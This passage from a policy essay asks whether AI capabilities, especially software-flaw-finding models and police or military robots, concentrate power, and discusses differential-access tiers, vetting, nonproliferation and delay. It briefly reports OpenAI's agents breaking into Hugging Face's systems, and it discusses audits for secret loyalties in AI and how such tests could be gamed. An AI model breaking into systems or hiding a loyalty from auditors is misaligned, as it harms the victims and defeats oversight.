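These capabilities would have identical effects in the same hands, yet on average the costly one concentrates power about five times as much. The whole difference comes from access, but someone who knew only what the capabilities were like could have predicted it with reasonably good estimates of the probabilities. People who attribute the effect to access and people who attribute it to the capability could therefore both be right, because the capability is one of the causes of access. This somewhat supports the weak form of Winner's claim, that a technology can suit some arrangements better than others.

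Predictions will be easier for a capability whose features all favour the same regime. Finding software flaws is expensive at first, dangerous and useful to spies, which all favour few holders, but it is also fairly easy to copy. This suggests that a few organisations will have the capability for some months before anyone with suitable hardware can get it. In such a case, we could treat the probabilities as shares of time, but that would underrate the early months if the first holders could use them to gain a lasting advantage.

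### Whether law and policy can break the link

One reply is that people choose who may hold a capability, so laws and company policies can override the outcome its features make likely. The restricted releases of 2026 partly support this. Anthropic could have kept Mythos to itself or sold it to a single agency, but it gave many organisations access through Project Glasswing. It also sold Fable, the version with more safeguards, which made most of the model's capabilities more widely available while a smaller group kept the rest.

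Even under these policies, the models' capabilities still influenced who could use them. The companies restricted the models because the models were dangerous, and only a few companies could make that choice because the models were so expensive to build. The restrictions may also have made the capability harder to copy. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 lagged so far behind on exploits. One possible reason is that closed models refuse to write exploits for most customers, so a developer distilling them gets few examples to train on.

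Open releases are better evidence that people can choose differently. Moonshot and Z.ai publish models about as capable as those American companies kept closed a few months earlier. The leading American companies don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Such similar capabilities can't easily explain this difference on their own.

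The Manhattan Institute wants to use the law to change the American companies' choice. The companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. In return, the institute would require them to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would then partly determine how long access stayed exclusive.

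A model is much harder to restrict by law once it is open. A government that orders a company to publish a model can't collect every copy afterwards. This permanence can also help people who would otherwise need a company's approval. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web.

Governments can also act on cost and copying. The United States has tightened its rules on how Asian data centres rent computing power to Chinese companies, while American AI companies have made their models harder to distil. Tom's Hardware attributes the possible nine-month lag to these changes and cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. Such measures could keep dangerous models away from attackers for longer, but they would also extend the leading American companies' exclusive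 access. In the worked example, a lag of nine months instead of four was enough to give the large actor a lasting majority.

The link between a capability and who gets to hold it is hardest to break when those who would have to pass a law restricting access want the capability themselves. An independent legislature could stop the police from buying facial recognition, and courts could enforce the ban. In China, the government would have had to forbid its own police to buy a tool that helped keep it in power.

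## What to develop, restrict or share if most of the effect comes from access

Even if most of AI's effect on the distribution of power comes from access, some of the people who worry most about concentrated power still want to choose which capabilities to build. Others focus on who gets them, and a funder could put all its effort there if it seemed hardly to matter which capabilities people develop first. Others would rather keep certain capabilities from spreading at all.

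### Defences that work whoever is in charge

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes in *d/acc* (2025) speeding up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, as long as they don't hand more power to central authorities. He thinks these two aims support each other, because decentralised and liberal societies do best where defence is easy. He expects people to fight until the strongest party rules the rest if defence is hard.

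This adds a condition to Bostrom's differential technological development. The condition matters because defence can also entrench a ruler. A castle protects its lord from the villagers as well as from other lords. Buterin says he doesn't want that kind of defence, and that technology should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". His examples include cleaner indoor air, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions, and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should).

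A funder who thinks that access explains most of the effect can still use this advice, because the effects of some technologies depend much less on who has them. An air filter protects whoever breathes the air, and nobody is less safe because the neighbours have one. A model that finds software flaws can make other people less safe, depending on who has it. Formal verification is somewhere in between, since it would protect a dissident's phone and the secret police's files equally well.

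The objection Buterin found most compelling, from the AI safety community, was that good defences might take decades while superintelligence might be only about six years away, so people would also need to slow down the dangerous technologies. In reply, he suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI, starting with its users. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

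In his December 2025 essay "Balance of Power", he also calls for compulsory diffusion, which would require anyone who holds an advanced technology to let it spread. In the worked example, this would undo the concentration caused by capability one, which doubles its holder's weight. Even if the government enforced the rule strictly, it would do nothing about capability two, which favours actors who are already large.

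### Promote, manage or deny

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is mostly about who should get a capability that already exists. It deals with AI's cyber skills and recommends differential access, so that defenders get more than attackers do. Developers would choose among three approaches:

- *Promote access*, for lower-risk capabilities. The developer offers them widely, perhaps as an open model, and may pay or help important defenders to adopt them.
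- *Manage access*, for medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks who its users are and gives some of them more than others.
- *Deny by default*, for the highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the skills of a state. Only a few defenders get access, under close monitoring.

To choose an approach, the developer first rates the model's cyber skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state), using its highest score in any area. The developer then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software, and rates possible recipients by how securely they could use the model and how much other people depend on them.

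Under managed access, a major maker of operating systems might get the full model with very few safeguards. A small security firm might get a version that can demonstrate how to exploit a flaw but won't plan an attack on a particular target. A developer or government that denies access by default could still help others by using the model to stage realistic attacks on their systems and reporting the weaknesses it finds.

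This is a sensible way to limit misuse, but the criteria favour organisations that are already powerful. Large software companies tend to have the best security and the most people depending on them, so they would usually qualify first. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that its tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. It also warns that tight restrictions could leave most defenders without capabilities that hostile states are using against them.

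To use the tiers against concentrated power, a developer would also have to ask who would gain power over whom if a given applicant got access. The developer can't tell this from a score of 0 to 6, because a model gets the same score whoever holds it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, asks who sets the tiers, whether they publish their criteria, and what recourse a rejected applicant has. These questions matter more if the aim is to spread power, since whoever runs the tiers is powerful too.

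Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped propose the tiers, have since put more weight on promoting access. Their *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) compares restricted access to a lockdown in a pandemic, which gains time but cures nobody. It recommends deciding which defenders need help first, turning models into tools those defenders can use, and getting the tools to them. A hospital with permission to use a model still needs someone who can install a patch without stopping life-support equipment.

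The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) is more critical of restrictions. It argues that they give a few companies and US agencies more control over AI and divert money and attention from repairing weak systems. But it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It therefore disagrees with Ee and Kraprayoon mostly about how long restrictions should last and what else governments should pay for in the meantime.

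### Holding a capability back

Some people put more weight on stopping advanced capabilities from spreading. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for limiting their spread because reckless or hostile groups could use them to cause pandemics or major cyberattacks. It also raises the question of how people could still get the benefits of wide access, for example by using models on a developer's servers under light monitoring.

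"Holding back" a capability can mean that nobody develops it or that its developer doesn't share it. These affect power very differently, because the second gives the developer exclusive access. The most extreme form of denying access by default leaves the capability with only the developer and governments. So a company that doesn't release a model because it might concentrate power may concentrate power by withholding it.

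Restrictions on the spread of AI are also hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limiting nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Those limits were somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The closest equivalent for AI is computing power, but it is a weaker bottleneck because later developers need much less of it.

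Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, is more realistic and less authoritarian than nonproliferation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion, as a complement to limiting diffusion. Limits become less feasible as more developers appear, and they block good uses along with bad ones.

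A few kinds of AI misuse also require things that are hard to get. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* gives the example of biological attacks, which may still require DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and controlled materials. Governments can check orders for these whichever model the buyer used. Where such checks are possible, they may be the best option, because they reduce misuse without requiring anyone to decide who may use AI. Software attacks seem to offer no similar checkpoint, because they need little more than a computer.

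### Fewer holders or fewer misusers

These policies conflict because each new person or organisation that gains a capability usually makes it less concentrated but could also misuse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is right that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, but a developer still has to decide how many applicants to accept.

Suppose the large actor in the worked example already has capability one, and someone has to decide how many of the six small actors should get it too.

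| Small actors with the capability | Concentration index | Fall due to the latest addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | – |
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.235 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.220 | 0.015 |

Each small actor added lowers the index by less than the one before. But if they are all equally likely to cause a serious misuse, each one increases the expected number of serious misuses by the same amount. So it may be best to add some of them but not all.

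Suppose we would accept one more percentage point of misuse risk for every 0.01 fall in the index. If each small actor has a 4% chance of causing a serious misuse, the large actor should remain the only holder, because adding even one small actor isn't worth the risk. At 2%, four small actors should get the capability, and at 1%, all six should. How much risk to accept for a given fall in the index is a value judgement, and someone who feared a takeover more than a cyberattack would accept more holders.

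Vetting can improve on all of this if it works. Suppose four of the small actors have a 1% chance of causing a serious misuse and the other two have a 5% chance. If nobody can tell them apart, the average chance is about 2.3%, and only three should get the capability. If vetting identifies the four safer actors, all four should get it, which reduces both concentration and the risk of misuse. An article in War on the Rocks recommends letting named defenders use a capability freely while logging everything they do. Logging could have a similar benefit by deterring misuse, but only if somebody independent reads the logs.

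Sharing a capability with a group of vetted holders is better than limiting it to one holder or opening it to everyone when the chance of serious misuse is moderate, or when vetting can pick out the safer applicants. A single holder looks better if one misuse could kill millions of people, although in that case it may be better still if nobody develops the capability. Opening it to everyone looks better if misuse does little damage or attackers already have something just as good.

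The holders must also be able to oppose one another. In the example, the large actor's share of the votes falls to exactly half when two small actors also have the capability, and to 47% when three do. But three small actors that rent their computers from the large one may not dare to vote against it, so counting partners can overstate how widely a capability has spread.

It can also understate how many people could misuse the capability, since every partner has employees and suppliers. According to Just Security, at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Vetting a company's managers does little to prevent people from getting in through a contractor.

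Misuse could itself concentrate power. Buterin warns that where attack is easy, someone may pose as everyone's protector and stay at the top permanently. A devastating AI-enabled attack could also give a government an excuse to suspend civil liberties, as the Reichstag fire did in 1933. Giving everyone a tool that strongly favours attackers could therefore spread power for a year but leave it more concentrated for a generation afterwards.

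The same conflict arises over how many organisations should build the most advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that might eventually absorb the other projects. It acknowledges that going from perhaps four projects to perhaps one would concentrate power further, and says Congress and the courts would need to oversee the partnership closely.

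Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether a single project would be good overall, and tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It is also uncertain whether one project would be more secure, since spies would have fewer systems to attack but a project of that importance might provoke larger attacks sooner. Forethought recommends improving whichever arrangement comes about instead of trying to make a single project more likely, which seems sensible given this uncertainty.

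### What the choice of research can still change

A funder with no influence over access can still do some good by choosing what to develop. The case for delaying a capability is clearest when it would concentrate power even under equal access, because better access rules would not solve the problem.

Buterin gave a possible example in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI system grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If they grow faster than that, a system that starts slightly ahead keeps increasing its lead. Capability two works this way, and applying it twice would turn a fourfold lead into one of almost 23 to 1. AI that improves AI could have this effect if the companies with the best models and the most computing power gained the most from it. But companies have strong commercial reasons to build such systems, so delaying them would probably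 require regulation as well as a change in research funding.

Funders should also consider capabilities whose access restrictions won't last. Suppose a developer can keep a model that finds software flaws from attackers for six months, but hospitals need two years to replace their old software. The restriction helps, but it leaves the hospitals exposed for eighteen months. Delaying the model by a year would reduce their exposure to six months, if no other developer released a similar model in the meantime.

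Wide access can also end suddenly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on the market, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, according to RUSI. Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying. A policy that relied on those models to spread power would have failed immediately, even with dozens of separate customers, because they all depended on one company subject to one government.

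Some technologies could make an access rule last longer. Buterin suggests fitting industrial AI hardware with a chip that stops it from running unless three international bodies approve every week, at least one of them with no military ties. Each approval would cover all such hardware or none, so nobody could quietly exempt an army. But the three bodies would have an extraordinary veto, and the chips would work only for a while, because Buterin thinks whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

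If attackers are going to catch up anyway, funders can try to have the defences ready first. Ee and Kraprayoon want developers to train models on tasks that favour defenders, such as writing patches, deciding which flaws are most urgent and tracking what software an organisation runs. In the earlier calculation, suppose both sides find 90% of 100 flaws. If better tools let the defender fix two-thirds of what it finds in time instead of one-third, the attacker's usable flaws fall from 63 to 36, even though the attacker's tools are as good as before.

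Governments already fund a little of this. The American health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch security flaws in hospital systems, with a simulated hospital network for testing them. But the Stimson Center reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. A government that restricts models while cutting defence wastes the time that the restrictions give it to prepare.

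Making AI cyber defence cheaper could matter as much as making it more effective. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that the best models may be too expensive for defenders to run across all their systems, while attackers only need to search one part. Research that makes defensive models cheaper to run would therefore help small organisations more than research that sets a new record on a hacking benchmark.

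Funders can also pay for tools that help outsiders check how powerful actors use AI. These include secure logs, tests for secret loyalties, and cryptographic proofs that let someone confirm a claim without seeing the private data behind it. These tools are needed because outside scrutiny is still weak. According to RUSI, there is no shared understanding of how much access independent evaluators need, and the US government uses a classified threshold to decide which models it previews.

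The effect of these tools also depends on who holds them. A system that searches AI logs for signs of a plot could help a legislature watch a president or a president watch the legislature. If only one company has the best test for secret loyalties, its chief executive could use the test to check how well a loyalty is hidden. Publishing the whole test also has a drawback, because someone trying to cheat could then practise against it. It is probably better for several independent auditors to have the tools and keep some of their test questions private.

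### A procedure, and two capabilities to try it on

Someone deciding what to do about a particular capability can work through four steps:

1. Name the capability narrowly, and list the actors who might gain or lose power because of it.
2. Apply the four readings of "power-concentrating": every-regime, equal-access, average and marginal.
3. Estimate how long an access rule would last, and compare that with the time that defences or laws would need.
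4. Choose a lever. Delay the capability, or limit its deployment, if it concentrates power even under equal access. Widen access if it does so only in a few hands, but use vetting if misuse would be serious. Bring defences forward if the access rule won't last long enough.

The table applies these steps to finding software flaws and to replacing the staff of police forces and armies. Its answers are judgements based on the evidence so far.

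| Step | Finding software flaws | Replacing police and soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Finding unknown flaws in widely used software | Patrolling, making arrests and fighting with few or no human staff |
| Main actors | Intelligence agencies, criminals, large software firms, small organisations, volunteer maintainers | Heads of government, police and soldiers, courts, legislatures, citizens, foreign states |
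| Every-regime reading | No: it spreads power if only maintainers have it | Not quite: it could help a small country resist a large one |
| Equal-access reading | Unclear: it depends on how fast weaker defenders make repairs | Yes: rulers need fewer people, whatever citizens have |
| Average reading | Probably yes, because a few organisations get it first | Yes, strongly, because governments are the likeliest holders |
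| Marginal reading | Probably yes, because today's holders include very large firms and the US government | Yes, where a government already uses such systems |
| How long an access rule would last | Months, until open models catch up | A limit on the government lasts while others can enforce it |
| Lever | Early access for varied, vetted defenders; faster repairs; wider access as copies appear | Delay deployment, above all in policing; set legal limits while staff are still needed |

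Wide access to AI that finds software flaws could come to mostly help defenders within a few years, if small organisations learn to fix flaws quickly. Delaying the research would postpone that benefit and let agencies with their own tools keep their advantage. It therefore seems better to develop the capability and use the months before it spreads to fix flaws.

Mythos was also a fairly easy case, because the developer knew which defenders to contact and they could make good use of a head start. An article on Lawfare notes that the defenders who controlled important software, such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, could use a private version of the model first.

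For police and armies, it is much less clear who would be on such a list. Governments are restrained by needing people who might refuse their orders, and giving courts or opposition parties early access to robot soldiers would not restore that restraint. A head start is still useful, but legislators would have to use the time to pass laws.

For robots, it mostly makes more sense to restrict deployment than capabilities. A robot that patrols a warehouse uses much the same skills as one that patrols a street, so delaying one without the other would be very hard. But legislators can forbid the police to use patrol robots, and funders can refuse to pay for specialised systems such as robots for breaking up demonstrations.

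Treating police and armies separately also helps. A country that delays military AI may fall behind a hostile neighbour, which could leave its people with less power than before. A police force has no foreign rival, so a country that delays police AI gives up little more than the savings and any improvement in public safety. Countries could therefore delay replacing police officers even if they felt unable to delay replacing soldiers.

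In the worked example, the small actors could still outvote the large one if the law limited replacement to one-half. But a president would not need a robot majority in the whole army if every unit near the capital consisted of robots, so the limit would also have to apply to each command.

Private companies can't be relied on to enforce such limits. According to RUSI, after Anthropic and the US defence department disagreed over using Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government designated the company a "supply chain risk" and Anthropic sued. If one supplier refuses, a government that has others can usually find one willing to agree. Safety laws may not help either, since Buterin expects governments to exempt their own armed forces by default. A law would have to cover the police and the army explicitly, and legislators would have to pass it while the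 government still needed many people to enforce its orders.

### The cost of mislabelling

People can wrongly judge that a capability concentrates power, or fail to notice that it does. How sure they need to be before delaying the capability depends on which mistake would be worse.

Let *D* be the cost of delaying a capability that would not have concentrated power, and *L* the loss from failing to delay one that would. If *p* is the probability that it would concentrate power, then delay has the lower expected cost when:

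*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

Suppose that a needless delay in replacing police officers does 1 unit of harm, while failing to delay does 20 because the government becomes impossible to remove. Delay is then worthwhile if the probability of that outcome is above about 5%. For software flaws, suppose that either mistake does 5 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 50%. If delay would prevent only a fifth of the loss, because other developers would soon build the same thing, the harm from failing to delay (*L*) falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone could reasonably delay one capability on weak evidence and insist on strong evidence before delaying another.

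If funders wrongly label finding software flaws as a power-concentrating capability, maintainers lose a tool they could have used to fix them. Criminals and intelligence agencies may get it anyway, from an open model or their own researchers. The label can also cause power to concentrate, since it gives companies and governments a reason to keep the capability to themselves. Once they set up a licensing system, they may be slow to dismantle it even if the danger passes.

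The opposite mistake would be to treat automated policing as an access problem that fair rules can fix later. A city might buy patrol robots under a strict contract, with a judge to review their use, and see no trouble for ten years. By then it might have few human officers left. If a new mayor ignored the judge, nobody in the police could refuse the mayor's orders, and rebuilding a human force would take years and need the mayor's approval.

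This second mistake is usually harder to reverse, which is a good reason to be more cautious about replacing security staff than about finding flaws. But a needless delay isn't always easy to undo. If a funder mistakenly held back research on finding flaws for a year, an agency that already had the capability would spend that year finding ways into systems that nobody else knew how to repair.
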